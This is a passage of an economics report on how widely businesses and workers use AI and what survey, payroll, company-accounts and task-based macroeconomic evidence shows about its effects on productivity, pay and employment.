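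Payment records don't rely on people's memory. According to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), more than half of the businesses that use Ramp, a company that handles business spending, were paying for an AI product in September 2026. Ramp's customers may well be keener on new software than the average firm, and the figure leaves out staff who use free versions.

### The Census Bureau's question and its three wordings

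The Census Bureau's survey is the best source for the share of American firms that use AI, because it covers employers of every size outside farming. The Bureau divides about 1.2 million businesses into six groups and surveys a different group every two weeks, so each business is asked once every twelve weeks. Bonney and colleagues report that only about 10 per cent respond, but they still had responses from 117,000 businesses over one winter.

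The Bureau has changed the question twice. At first it asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services", which was meant to exclude small tasks such as drafting e-mails. In November 2025 it began asking about "any of its business functions". On 19 October 2026, because of an executive order, it began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The early rates below come from *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). The later ones come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of the Bureau's results by the consultancy Kent Applied.

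| Wording | Earliest rate | Latest rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI in producing goods or services | 3.7% (September 2023) | about 10% (late 2025) |
| AI in any business function | 17.3% (two weeks to 16 November 2025) | 24.6% (two weeks to 4 October 2026) |
| "Super Intelligence" in any business function | 24.2% (two weeks to 18 October 2026) | 25.0% (two weeks to 1 November 2026) |

Figures within a row are comparable, but the jump from about 10 to about 18 per cent in late 2025 came mostly from the new question. Allen's figures imply that the rate among manufacturers rose from about 5 to 12 per cent between the two versions, presumably because many factories use AI in the office but not on the production line. The claim that adoption rose from 3.7 to 25 per cent in three years therefore mixes real growth with a change of definition. The rate nearly tripled in two years under the first wording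 and rose by about two fifths in less than a year under the second.

The change to "Super Intelligence" seems to have mattered much less. The rate fell by 0.4 points when the Bureau introduced the term, but it had fallen by 1.4 points between two rounds in early 2026 with the same wording, because each round reaches a different group of businesses. The new question also gives different examples, including coding and price forecasts, which might prompt some firms to say yes. Newsroom America's *Census Bureau Releases New Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data* (2026) announced a further round, published on 3 December, but gave no AI figure.

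Short dips in these data have misled people before. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart in which AI use at large firms appeared to fall from about 14 to 12 per cent. When Willison updated the chart a year later, the six-round average for firms with 250 or more staff had risen from around 30 per cent in February 2026 to 40.7 per cent in early October. Among firms with fewer than 50 staff, use was between 21 and 24 per cent.

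Most firms that use AI use it in a limited way. Bonney and colleagues found that 57 per cent of them use it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. According to Tabarrok, 64 per cent made no changes to the business in order to use AI, 15 per cent trained existing staff, and just over 1 per cent hired anyone with AI skills. A firm that made no changes probably has some staff who use a chatbot to write, and the Bureau's statistics count it as an adopter.

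### What executives report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) put the same questions to nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries between November 2025 and January 2026. Some form of AI was in use at 69 per cent of firms: 78 per cent in the United States, 71 in Britain, 65 in Germany and 59 in Australia. The American figure comes from the Atlanta Fed, which weights firms by staff, so it does not contradict the Census Bureau's 18 per cent. Across the four countries, 41 per cent of firms used language models to write text, which is the more relevant figure for judging language models.

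The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, less than 4 per cent of a 40-hour week. In a typical week, about 28 per cent did not use it at all, 41 per cent used it for up to an hour, and 7 per cent used it for more than five hours. Most are chief executives or finance directors, who can require others to use the tools.

About nine in ten respondents reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. Yotzov and colleagues defined productivity as sales per employee and offered five answers, from a large fall to a large rise. They counted a small effect as 2.5 per cent and a large one as 7.5 per cent, which gave an average productivity gain from AI of 0.29 per cent over the three years and essentially no change in employment. Similarly, Tabarrok reports Census Bureau figures showing that 95.7 per cent of firms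 that used AI saw no change in total employment, 2.3 per cent saw an increase and 2.0 per cent saw a decrease.

This is strong evidence that AI had not transformed the typical firm by the end of 2025, but weaker evidence that it had no effect. If a firm's sales per employee rose by 3 per cent in a year when it also raised prices and lost a competitor, its finance director can hardly know how much a chatbot contributed, and might naturally answer "no effect". Many firms had also only just started using AI. In Britain, the share using it rose from 61 to 71 per cent during 2025, and the three years in question ended just as coding agents became much better.

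The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three years, though 60 per cent expect no effect on productivity. Yotzov and colleagues show that their respondents are good at predicting their own firms' sales and staffing a year ahead. But those forecasts mostly concern familiar changes, and nobody can yet check how well executives forecast the effect of a new technology.

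Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed about 750 finance chiefs of American firms, who reported that AI had improved productivity, especially in finance and highly skilled services. The gains they perceived were larger than those the researchers could measure. The researchers describe adoption as widespread but shallow, with most firms renting AI from suppliers and investing little themselves.

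The gap has two plausible explanations. The finance chiefs may be overestimating the gains, or the gains may be real but slow to reach the accounts. Baslandze and colleagues find that the gains come mainly from new products and higher demand, and less from lower costs. A delay would fit this finding, because a better product does not raise revenue until customers buy it. If delay explains the gap, measured gains should catch up over the next few years.

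### What workers report

Surveys of workers give similar results when they ask similar questions, though their headline figures vary as much as those from surveys of firms. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that in March 2026, 55 per cent of workers had used AI on the job for at least one of eleven tasks. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), which covered 20,275 workers that summer, found that 45 per cent used AI regularly, defined as at least once a month. Another 10 per cent had tried it once or twice, so 55 per cent had used it at least once.

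Bick, Blandin and Deming survey 5,000 to 6,000 working-age adults every quarter and ask those with jobs whether they use generative AI for work. The table compares their results with those of the Census Bureau and the polling company Gallup. The Gallup results come from Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026).

| Share of all workers | Census Bureau, March 2026 | Bick, Blandin and Deming | Gallup, February 2026 |
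|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI for work at all | 55% | 45% (spring 2026) | 50% |
| Used it in the last week | about 38% | 39% (spring 2026) | not comparable |
| Use it daily | 13% | 12% (November 2025) | 13% |

The Census Bureau gives weekly and daily use as shares of users, and the table converts them into shares of all workers. The surveys differ most on how many people use AI at all, which depends on whether respondents count having tried it once in the past year. Their estimates of weekly and daily use are close. About one worker in eight uses AI daily, which is a better guide to how far it has entered ordinary work than the headline figure of half. A Federal Reserve household survey of October 2025, reported by The Washington Times (2026), is hard to reconcile with the others because it found only one worker in four using generative AI on the job.

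Use of generative AI at work fell in the newest wave of Bick, Blandin and Deming's survey. It had risen from 31.0 per cent in late 2024 to 45.2 per cent in spring 2026 (*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*), but was 40.5 per cent in August 2026 (Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*). Chance alone would not usually produce a fall of nearly five points in a sample of this size, though an online survey's results can also change if different people happen to join it. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* notes that another survey, by Hartley and colleagues, had already shown a decline, while Gallup's showed growth. One wave is too little evidence to conclude that workers are giving up on AI, but it is a reason not to extrapolate the earlier rise.

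Occupation only partly explains who uses AI. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), by Bick, Blandin and colleagues, finds that people use generative AI across many occupations and tasks, but that in most of them fewer than half of workers do. Exposure scores, which estimate what a model could help with, explain some of the differences between occupations but far from all. Two accountants with similar clients may therefore differ more in their use of AI than the average accountant and the average lawyer, which a forecast based on job descriptions would miss.

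### How many hours people say they save

In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming ask people who used generative AI at work in the previous week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. They count non-users as saving no time and divide the total hours saved by everyone's working hours. They estimate that generative AI saved 1.4 per cent of working hours in late 2024 and 2.2 per cent in spring 2026. In August it was 2.1 per cent, or about 50 minutes of a 40-hour week for the average worker.

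In the same wave, workers spent 5.3 per cent of their hours using generative AI, or about 2.1 hours of a 40-hour week. They estimated that the same work would have taken nearly 3 hours without it, a saving of about 28 per cent, close to what researchers measured in the trial with consultants. The total saving is small mainly because people use AI for a small part of the week. If the answers are right, heavier use could greatly increase the saving, even if the models stopped improving.

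Time savings also vary widely between people, which an average does not show. Among those who had used AI at work in the previous week, the Census Bureau found that 25 per cent saved less than an hour, 31 per cent one to two hours, 15 per cent three to four, and 15 per cent more than four. One in ten saved no time, and 3 per cent said they had lost time by using AI. Lazer and colleagues found that 9 per cent of all workers reported saving at least eight hours a week, and that this group accounted for over half of the hours saved.

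These two results are hard to reconcile. The Census figures imply that only about 6 per cent of all workers saved more than four hours, while Lazer and colleagues found that 9 per cent saved at least eight. Use may have grown between March and the summer, but Lazer and colleagues also recruited through an online panel that was not a random sample, and people who fill in online surveys may be keener on AI than others. Their estimate of how concentrated the savings are is probably more reliable than their estimate of the total, since it agrees with the OpenAI records, in which a minority of staff generated most of the text.

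### Why these answers may mislead

METR's first trial with programmers showed that people can be badly wrong about how much time they save. Most office workers have even less basis for judging their savings than those programmers, who had at least estimated beforehand how long each task would take.

An honest answer to the usual survey question can also be misleading. Suppose a manager spends an hour using a chatbot to write a twelve-page market summary that she would never have commissioned otherwise. Writing it by hand would have taken six hours. She would correctly report that AI saved her five hours, but she has one hour less than if she had skipped the summary. Whether she gained anything depends on what the summary was worth, which the survey doesn't measure. It also omits the time colleagues spend reading or correcting the summary.

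Estimates of the average time saved also depend on an assumption about the heaviest savers. The highest answer in Bick, Blandin and Deming's survey is "more than 4 hours", so they must decide what that means on average. Applying the same brackets to the Census Bureau's results, and using the midpoint of each lower bracket, gives an average saving of about 1.9 hours per user if the top group saved five hours each, and about 2.6 if they saved ten. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* calls such measurements "inherently approximate". Estimates for the whole economy based on these answers are subject to the same uncertainty.

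Surveys can also underestimate how much people use AI and benefit from it. Some employees hide their use from managers, and a few may hide it from surveys too. People may also forget the AI built into software they already had. Estimates of time saved leave out improvements in quality that employers value, such as a better report that took just as long to write.

Time saved need not lead to more output, even when the estimate of the saving is accurate. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation's *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* (2026), six in ten AI users at small firms said they put the time they saved into more or better work. Some of the others may have gone home earlier, which benefits them but does not raise the firm's sales. Employers seem to be noticing the time saved. Lazer and colleagues found that where almost everyone at a workplace uses AI, 66 per cent of workers said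 their employer expected more of them than before, compared with 25 per cent where only a few people use it.

American workers reported much larger gains from AI than American executives did. In late 2025 workers said that generative AI was saving them about 2 per cent of their hours. Turning all of that time into sales would have raised sales per employee by about 2 per cent, but executives surveyed at the same time put AI's total effect on sales per employee over three years at roughly a quarter of one per cent. Some workers probably overestimated their savings, and some executives probably missed gains too small to see in their accounts. Saved time may also be hard to turn into sales when the rest of the business runs as it did before, and few firms had changed anything in order to use AI.

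## Company results and employment records

In late 2025 workers said that AI was saving them time, while executives reported almost no effect on their firms' sales. Unlike these opinions, payroll records and company accounts do not depend on anyone's memory, but they reflect everything that happens to a firm, so researchers have to separate AI's effect from other influences.

### Danish payroll records

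The best evidence on pay comes from Denmark. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed workers in eleven occupations that chatbots can help with, including accountants, teachers, journalists, software developers and office clerks. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered in November and December 2024. Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, linked the answers to monthly records of each person's pay, hours and occupation.

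About 43 per cent of workers said their employer encouraged chatbot use, and 6 per cent said their employer banned it. Where the employer did nothing, 41 per cent of workers had used a chatbot at work and 7 per cent used one daily. Where the employer encouraged use, supplied a chatbot and trained staff, 93 per cent had used one, 28 per cent used one daily, and 19 per cent said they saved more than an hour a day.

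Chatbot users earned about 9 per cent more than similar non-users in the same occupation if their employer encouraged chatbots, and 4 per cent more if it did not. But according to pay records, these gaps already existed when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so Humlum and Vestergaard compared changes in pay instead of levels.

Their estimates of the effect on earnings, hours and hourly wages were all close to zero, and they rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent two years after ChatGPT's launch. They found no significant effect on earnings in any of the eleven occupations, or among daily users or people who reported saving more than an hour a day. Employment and wage bills changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at other workplaces.

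Output can rise without a rise in pay. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, put the average time saving at 3 per cent. If employers had passed a third of that on to workers, pay would have risen by 1 per cent, which is within the newer paper's margin of error. The result is harder to explain this way for workers who reported saving the most time. An hour is about 13 per cent of a Danish working day, and a third of that would be a raise of more than 4 per cent. These workers may have overestimated their savings, as METR's programmers did, or their employers may have kept the benefit. Humlum and Vestergaard had company financial data only up to 2022, so they could not check whether sales or profits rose.

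Comparing users with non-users also misses anything that affects both groups. For example, firms without chatbots might stop hiring because they expect to buy them soon. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore checked the eleven occupations as a whole and found that these occupations' share of all Danish hours and earnings had stayed at about 20 per cent.

Chatbot users did change occupation more often than non-users, so the method could detect an effect. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who switched than for other Danish workers. That comparison probably overstates the benefit of chatbots, since people often change occupation for a raise.

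The records end in December 2024, a year before coding agents improved sharply. They are strong evidence that two years of chatbots had not changed pay or staffing in the occupations most likely to be affected, but they provide no evidence about agents.

### Firms that adopted AI of any kind

Some studies of company accounts do find gains. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues used surveys of more than 12,000 European firms from 2019 to 2024. According to aleximas's summary, adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4 per cent on average, employment did not fall, and workers at the adopting firms received higher wages.

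Well-run firms tend to adopt new technology early, so in a simple comparison the benefits of good management would look like benefits of AI. The researchers tried to avoid this by matching each European firm with similar American ones. They reasoned that if a Danish furniture maker's American counterparts use AI, the Danish firm is more likely to use it too, however good its own managers are. The method would give misleading results if something else, such as a furniture boom, raised both AI adoption in America and productivity in Denmark.

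The study counts every kind of AI, and much of the period it covers came before ChatGPT. A factory that used image recognition to find faulty parts in 2021 would count as an adopter. The 4 per cent is evidence that firms can profit from AI in general, but only indirect evidence about language models. The study's finding on training is also relevant to language models. Each extra percentage point spent on training staff added 5.9 points to the productivity gain. That is larger than the average gain, so part of it probably reflects better management at the firms that spend more on training.

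An American study by Babina and colleagues, covering the years before 2019, found that firms that invested more in AI staff grew faster. Each standard deviation of extra investment was associated with about 20 per cent more sales and 18 per cent more employees over eight years, but sales per worker did not rise significantly. The firms had used AI to develop more products, and hired people to make and sell them. If language models help firms in the same way, sales per worker is a poor measure of the benefit.

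### The claim that 95 per cent of projects fail

In August 2025 news outlets around the world reported that 95 per cent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. The figure comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from Project NANDA, which began at MIT and develops infrastructure for AI agents. The report draws on interviews with representatives of 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and a review of more than 300 public AI projects. The table shows the share of organisations that reached each stage.

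| Stage | General chatbots | Tools for a specific task |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 80% | 60% |
| Piloted | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented | 40% | 5% |

The 95 per cent covers every organisation outside the 5 per cent that succeeded, including the 80 per cent that never piloted a task-specific tool. A quarter of those that did pilot one succeeded. Success required users or executives to report a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit, so putting the tool to use was not enough. The report's opening summary described this result as 95 per cent of organisations getting "zero return".

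Wiblin (2026), who presents a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, made most of these points and noted that news reports had inflated the number of interviews from 52 to 150. If the 5 per cent came from the interviews, as Wiblin thinks, it represents two or three organisations. With three successes in 52, the true rate could plausibly be between about 1 and 16 per cent. The higher figure of a quarter is also uncertain, because it would rest on about ten organisations. Wiblin goes too far in saying that a quarter of custom projects quickly turned a profit, because a gain in productivity alone counted as success.

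The report recommends agents that remember and learn, and all four of its authors were working on such systems. Raynovich (2025), in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, complained that readers had to fill in a form to get the report. Challapally and colleagues do list many of the report's weaknesses, including that six months may be too short to judge a complex system and that their figures are only "directionally accurate".

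*Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies* (Romero, 2025) contrasts the NANDA claim with a Wharton business school survey published two months later, in which about 75 per cent of enterprises reported a positive return on generative AI. Wharton (2025) surveyed about 800 American business leaders online, and people who have approved a budget may be inclined to think it well spent. Neither study looked at accounts, so neither can establish how many companies make money from AI. NANDA's report is more useful as evidence of which tools staff use. Staff at more than 90 per cent of the organisations regularly used personal chatbots for work, while the expensive custom tools mostly stalled. One firm paid $50,000 for contract-analysis software, but its lawyer kept drafting in ChatGPT because she found the output better.

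### "Zero financial payoff"

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, wrote in October 2026, based on company accounts, that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech." His evidence, according to *Companies still don't quite know what to do with AI* (Peck, 2026), is that profit margins and revenue per worker have been flat at companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, outside the seven biggest technology companies. Fortune (2026) reports that profit margins at those seven rose from about 15 per cent to 25 per cent between early 2023 and early 2026, while margins at the other 493 stayed at around 10 per cent.

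These figures are good evidence that AI has not brought large companies a surge in profits. They cannot show that the effect is zero, because an average of 493 firms mixes heavy users with firms that barely use AI and has no comparison group. Margins also move for many other reasons. Slok (2026), in *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff*, notes that health care margins have halved since 2015, a decline that began long before ChatGPT. If AI had added half a percentage point to them, the chart would hardly show it. Finance chiefs reported gains of about that size to Baslandze and colleagues for 2025, roughly 0.8 per cent in finance and highly skilled services and 0.4 per cent in manufacturing and construction.

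Competition can also keep margins flat even when AI makes firms more efficient. In the invented firm below, AI lets 99 people do the work of 100 and cuts all costs by 1 per cent.

| | Before AI | With AI, same prices | With AI, prices cut by 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Sales | $10.00m | $10.00m | $9.90m |
| Costs | $9.00m | $8.91m | $8.91m |
| Profit margin | 10.0% | 10.9% | 10.0% |
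| Sales per worker | $100,000 | $101,010 | $100,000 |

If rivals have the same tools and everyone cuts prices, both of Slok's measures stay the same, even though each worker produces more and customers pay less. An economist would count the tool as useful in that case, although the firm's investors would gain nothing from it.

In February, Slok allowed that AI might follow a J-curve, with benefits that take time to appear, according to Fortune (2026). Slok also wrote in his October note that companies outside technology were pulling back on AI spending, according to Moore (2026) in *Top economist warns AI is giving ‘zero financial payoff’ to many firms*. The Census Bureau's adoption rate did not fall that autumn, but it measures how many firms use AI, and a firm can cut its spending and still use it.

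### What executives tell investors

Executives of listed companies discuss their results with investors in quarterly earnings calls. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's *AI and Productivity* (2026), by its researchers Kalyani, Ozkan and Sullivan, analysed about 490,000 transcripts of these calls from 5,198 American firms between 2000 and 2025, using a language model to label sentences about productivity and AI. AI's share of sentences about productivity rose from 1.5 per cent in late 2022 to 15.6 per cent in late 2025, according to IT Brew's *Executives are increasingly talking up AI productivity on earnings calls*.

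About 95 per cent of the sentences linking AI to productivity were about gains executives expected rather than gains they had made, a share that has barely changed since 2023. Some of this is how executives usually talk to investors. CIO Dive reports that about 75 per cent of other productivity talk was also about the future, although Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fed study*, uses the 75 per cent figure for a different comparison, the share of statements that describe productivity as rising.

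Executives have good reason to mention gains they have already made, since doing so might raise the share price. Three years of promises with few reported results are therefore better evidence of a delay than a survey that executives gained nothing by answering. The study also found that firms that spoke well of AI had increased their investment and research spending. This shows that their optimism is sincere, but it is not evidence that the spending has produced a return.

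### Young workers

Hiring can show whether firms find the models useful before profits do, because employers who take on fewer beginners for work that a model can do presumably trust the model with some of it. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, at Stanford, examined records from ADP, a large American payroll company. According to aleximas, by September 2025 employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 15 to 16 per cent relative to less exposed work. The researchers' August 2026 update found a gap of 19 per cent between young workers in these jobs and their peers. The absolute fall was smaller, at around 6 per cent from late 2022 to mid-2025, according to *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025). That paper's own data show earnings rising in exposed occupations and unemployment hardly changing.

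The decline may have started too early for AI to have caused all of it. In *AI-exposed Jobs Deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), Frank and colleagues found that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022. Graduates from 2021 onwards were already entering those jobs at lower rates than earlier cohorts. The Stanford team has since clarified that, once it allows for changes at individual firms, the link with AI exposure becomes statistically significant only in 2024. Both findings are consistent with something else having started the decline and AI later adding to it.

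The evidence is mixed on whether junior employment has fallen more at firms that use AI. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found the same fall in junior employment, but it was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. In the United States, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger used the résumés of 62 million workers and found that junior employment fell at firms that had adopted generative AI, mostly because those firms hired fewer people. They counted firms as adopters if they had advertised for staff to build AI into the business, which suggests a bigger commitment than encouraging chatbot use.

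Layoffs remain rare. *AI Is Retraining Workers, Not Replacing Them* (Slok, 2026) cites a New York Fed survey from August in which 34 per cent of service firms using AI were retraining staff and 4 per cent reported layoffs. These figures would not capture slower hiring. Employment records are therefore consistent with some firms replacing beginners' work with AI since 2024, but they do not yet show how many firms have done so.

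### How gains get lost on the way to the accounts

About 85 per cent of the Danish chatbot users said they moved the time they saved to other tasks, and fewer than 10 per cent said they took more breaks. But ten people who each save 3 per cent of a 37-hour week save 11 hours between them, less than a third of one job. The firm still pays ten salaries, and it gains only if those hours produce something that customers will pay for or let it avoid hiring later. If the ten people used the time to improve their filing system, the benefit would not appear in the firm's accounts.

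Some of the time goes into work that AI creates. Of the new AI-related tasks that Danish workers described, 35 per cent involved reviewing the models' output or checking that its use complied with the rules. Another 26 per cent involved fitting the tools into existing work, for example by writing a law firm's policy on AI. This integration work should shrink once the tools are in place, but firms will need to review output as long as the models make mistakes that matter.

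AI can also create work for people other than the user. Ten per cent of Danish teachers who had never used a chatbot said that AI had given them new work, mostly monitoring and responding to pupils' use of it. Suppose an office analyst saves two hours by letting a model turn rough notes into a twelve-page memo, but eight colleagues each need an extra 20 minutes to find its point. The analyst would truthfully report saving two hours, although the firm would have lost 40 minutes overall.

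Other gains are held up by parts of the business that haven't changed. Brian Elliott, a workplace consultant, told Peck that individuals report gains that don't show up in their companies' results. He said AI has sped up coding but has not helped firms decide what to do with the code. The code waiting for review at software companies is a similar case. As Lichtenberg notes, AI can speed up research or drafting, but two people still have to find a time to meet and turn up. Some firms are also afraid of changing too much. The consultant Rob Hornby said that companies that might be liable for an agent's mistake, such as banks, were stopping the activity. Hornby's firm sells advice on reorganisation, so it benefits if companies think they need to reorganise, but the Danish and European results on training support the same view.

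MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025) reports that the most successful companies interviewed saved $2 million to $10 million a year by ending contracts for outsourced customer service and document processing. Some cut their spending on outside creative agencies by 30 per cent. None of this involved changes to their own teams or budgets. The figures are the companies' own and come from the best cases, but the pattern is plausible. Ending a contract cuts spending at once, whereas a company that saves an employee's time still pays the salary. Firms that buy a lot of routine work from outside may therefore see savings in their accounts sooner than firms whose own staff do it.

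Finally, customers may receive the gain. Ozkan argues that when AI makes something abundant, such as marketing copy, its price tends to fall and the producer loses the saving. Book publishing is an extreme case. In a study that aleximas summarises, Reimers and Waldfogel found that new releases tripled between 2022 and 2025 while their average quality fell. The best 1,000 books released each month in a category improved, although the best 100 did not. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that the wider choice could eventually raise the benefit readers get, beyond what they pay, by 25 to 50 per cent. Almost none of that gain would appear in publishers' profits.

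## Calculations from task savings to the whole economy

Company accounts miss gains that go to customers. To include them, economists often estimate AI's effect on the whole economy by adding up the savings on individual tasks:

gain in total factor productivity ≈ share of GDP in the affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

If tasks that account for 5 per cent of GDP become 10 per cent cheaper to do, the economy can produce the same output with about 0.5 per cent fewer resources, whether the saving goes to firms or their customers. A task's share of GDP is measured in money, so an hour of a surgeon's work counts for more than an hour of a cleaner's.

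The formula comes from Hulten's theorem, under which a small efficiency gain in one activity raises a competitive economy's productivity in proportion to that activity's share of GDP. The theorem is only approximate for large gains, because people may spend a different share of their money on a task once it is much cheaper.

### Acemoglu's inputs

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applies the formula to the United States over ten years, using four numbers:

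1. About 20 per cent of the economy's tasks, by value, are exposed to AI, according to the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues.
2. Firms will find it profitable to automate 23 per cent of those tasks within ten years, which leaves 4.6 per cent of all tasks.
3. On those tasks AI cuts labour costs by 27 per cent on average, judging by the early experiments.
4. Labour makes up about 53 per cent of the cost of the tasks, so their total cost falls by about 14 per cent.

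Multiplying 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.53 gives a rise in total factor productivity of 0.66 per cent over the decade. An earlier draft gave 0.71 per cent, which critics still quote. Acemoglu (2024), in *Markets have overestimated AI-driven productivity gains, says MIT economist*, puts the growth of total factor productivity since the 1980s at around 0.5 per cent a year, so ten years of AI would add little more than one year of growth at that rate. He expects AI to raise GDP by about 1 per cent over the decade.

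Acemoglu treats 0.66 per cent as an upper limit because the experiments mostly used tasks that AI learns easily and where success is clear. Choosing a treatment for a patient with several illnesses depends far more on context, and it is harder to say afterwards whether the choice was right. He expects smaller savings on such work and lowers his estimate to about 0.55 per cent. That reduction is a judgement, and *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) points out that researchers have rarely measured how quickly the gains shrink as AI moves to harder tasks.

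### Which input matters most

Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, uses the same formula and ratings but puts the exposed share at 40 per cent. Arnon works at the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. The difference comes from how the two economists interpret the ratings. Eloundou and colleagues sorted tasks by how much of each AI could complete: none, up to half, 50 to 90 per cent, 90 to 99 per cent, or all of it. For convenience, they gave the categories scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

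According to Arnon, Acemoglu took a score of 0.5 to mean that AI could do half of a task, so he left out all tasks with that score and counted only those of which AI could do at least 90 per cent. Arnon's reading fits the original definitions better, so 20 per cent is probably too low even for the models of early 2023.

The table changes Acemoglu's inputs and keeps labour's share of costs at 53 per cent.

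| Inputs | Exposed | Profitable to automate | Labour saving | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% |
| Larger labour saving | 20% | 23% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Arnon's exposed share | 40% | 23% | 27% | 1.3% |
| Half of exposed tasks profitable | 20% | 50% | 27% | 1.4% |
| All exposed tasks profitable | 20% | 100% | 27% | 2.9% |
| More exposure, half profitable, larger saving | 40% | 50% | 40% | 4.2% |
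| More exposure, all profitable, larger saving | 40% | 100% | 40% | 8.5% |

The share of tasks that firms can profitably automate matters most, because the evidence for the 23 per cent figure is weak and the true share could plausibly be much higher. The figure comes from a 2024 study by Svanberg and colleagues of computer vision, which is AI that interprets images. A firm that wants a camera to spot faulty parts must usually pay to build and train a system for that one job, whereas a small office can use the same chatbot subscription for hundreds of tasks.

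The subscription is only part of the cost, though. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) cites Brynjolfsson's estimate that for each dollar firms spend on new technology, they are likely to spend another $9 or $10 on things like training and reorganisation. A task that looks profitable to automate at the price of the software may not be once these costs are included.

### Rival estimates

Arnon keeps the 23 per cent but assumes the labour saving will grow from 25 to 40 per cent over the coming decades. He also adds a term for how fast firms adopt AI, based on the spread of earlier technologies such as cloud computing. He puts the gain at 1.5 per cent by 2035, a little over twice Acemoglu's figure. He estimates that AI added 0.01 percentage points to annual growth in 2025 and that its contribution will peak at about 0.2 points in 2032.

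Other economists start from the time workers say they save. In the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), Bick, Blandin and Deming converted a reported saving of 1.4 per cent of all working hours in late 2024 into a productivity gain of 1.1 per cent. This implies that people are 33 per cent more productive in the hours they use AI, which is close to what experiments find. Quality Digest reports that data from early 2025 gave a saving of 1.6 per cent of hours and a productivity gain of up to 1.3 per cent since ChatGPT's launch.

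If workers reported their time savings accurately, the United States passed Acemoglu's ten-year ceiling on productivity gains within two years. But Bick and his co-authors warn that people may rest during the time they save. aleximas also notes that METR's first trial is a reason to doubt the self-reports.

The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, published in February 2026, puts AI's contribution over the previous year at 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points. The share of working hours in which people used generative AI rose from 4.1 to 5.7 per cent between late 2024 and mid-2025, and a review of studies in real workplaces found average gains of 15 to 30 per cent. Multiplying the 1.6-point rise by those gains gives 0.24 to 0.48 points. The Economist calls the estimate "almost certainly too generous", because it assumes that workers put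 all the saved time to good use.

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects fourteen forecasts, of which Acemoglu's is the lowest. The highest is extra growth of 30 percentage points a year, from an Epoch AI model in which AI takes over most of the economy's tasks. The model's lead author says he does not expect such growth in the next ten years. Several less extreme forecasts also use task savings. Aghion and Bunel applied Acemoglu's formula with their own reading of the research and got a median of 0.68 points a year, about ten times his figure. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimates 0.25 to 0.6 points a year. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a Marginal Revolution blog post on Acemoglu's draft, gives 0.71 points a year as a plausible figure.

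Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek are more optimistic. In 2023 they reasoned that if generative AI makes people 30 per cent more productive at cognitive work, and such work is 60 per cent of the economy, output rises by 18 per cent. They made no deduction for tasks where AI is not cost-effective or for people who don't use it, so their figure is better read as the gain from full use than as a forecast for a particular year.

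Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, estimates a gain of about 20 per cent over ten years from a randomised trial. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did short professional tasks, either unaided or with one of thirteen language models. Each year of model progress cut the time taken by about 8 per cent. If that continued for ten years, a task would take less than half as long as it does now. Merali multiplies the 19.9 per cent of tasks that are exposed by a productivity gain of 1.751 and a labour share of 0.57. This calculation omits the 23 per cent deduction and uses a productivity gain more than six times Acemoglu's 0.27.

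Two of the trial's results are reasons for caution. AI raised earnings per minute by $1.58 on analytical tasks but by only $0.34 on tasks that required other software, perhaps because participants had only a basic chatbot. Newer models did better work on their own, but the people using them did not hand in better work.

| Estimate | Main inputs | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% of tasks, 14% cheaper | 0.66% over ten years |
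| Arnon | nearly 10% of GDP at first, labour saving of 25% rising to 40% | 1.5% by 2035 |
| St. Louis Fed | 1.4 to 1.6% of hours saved | 1.1 to 1.3% since ChatGPT's launch |
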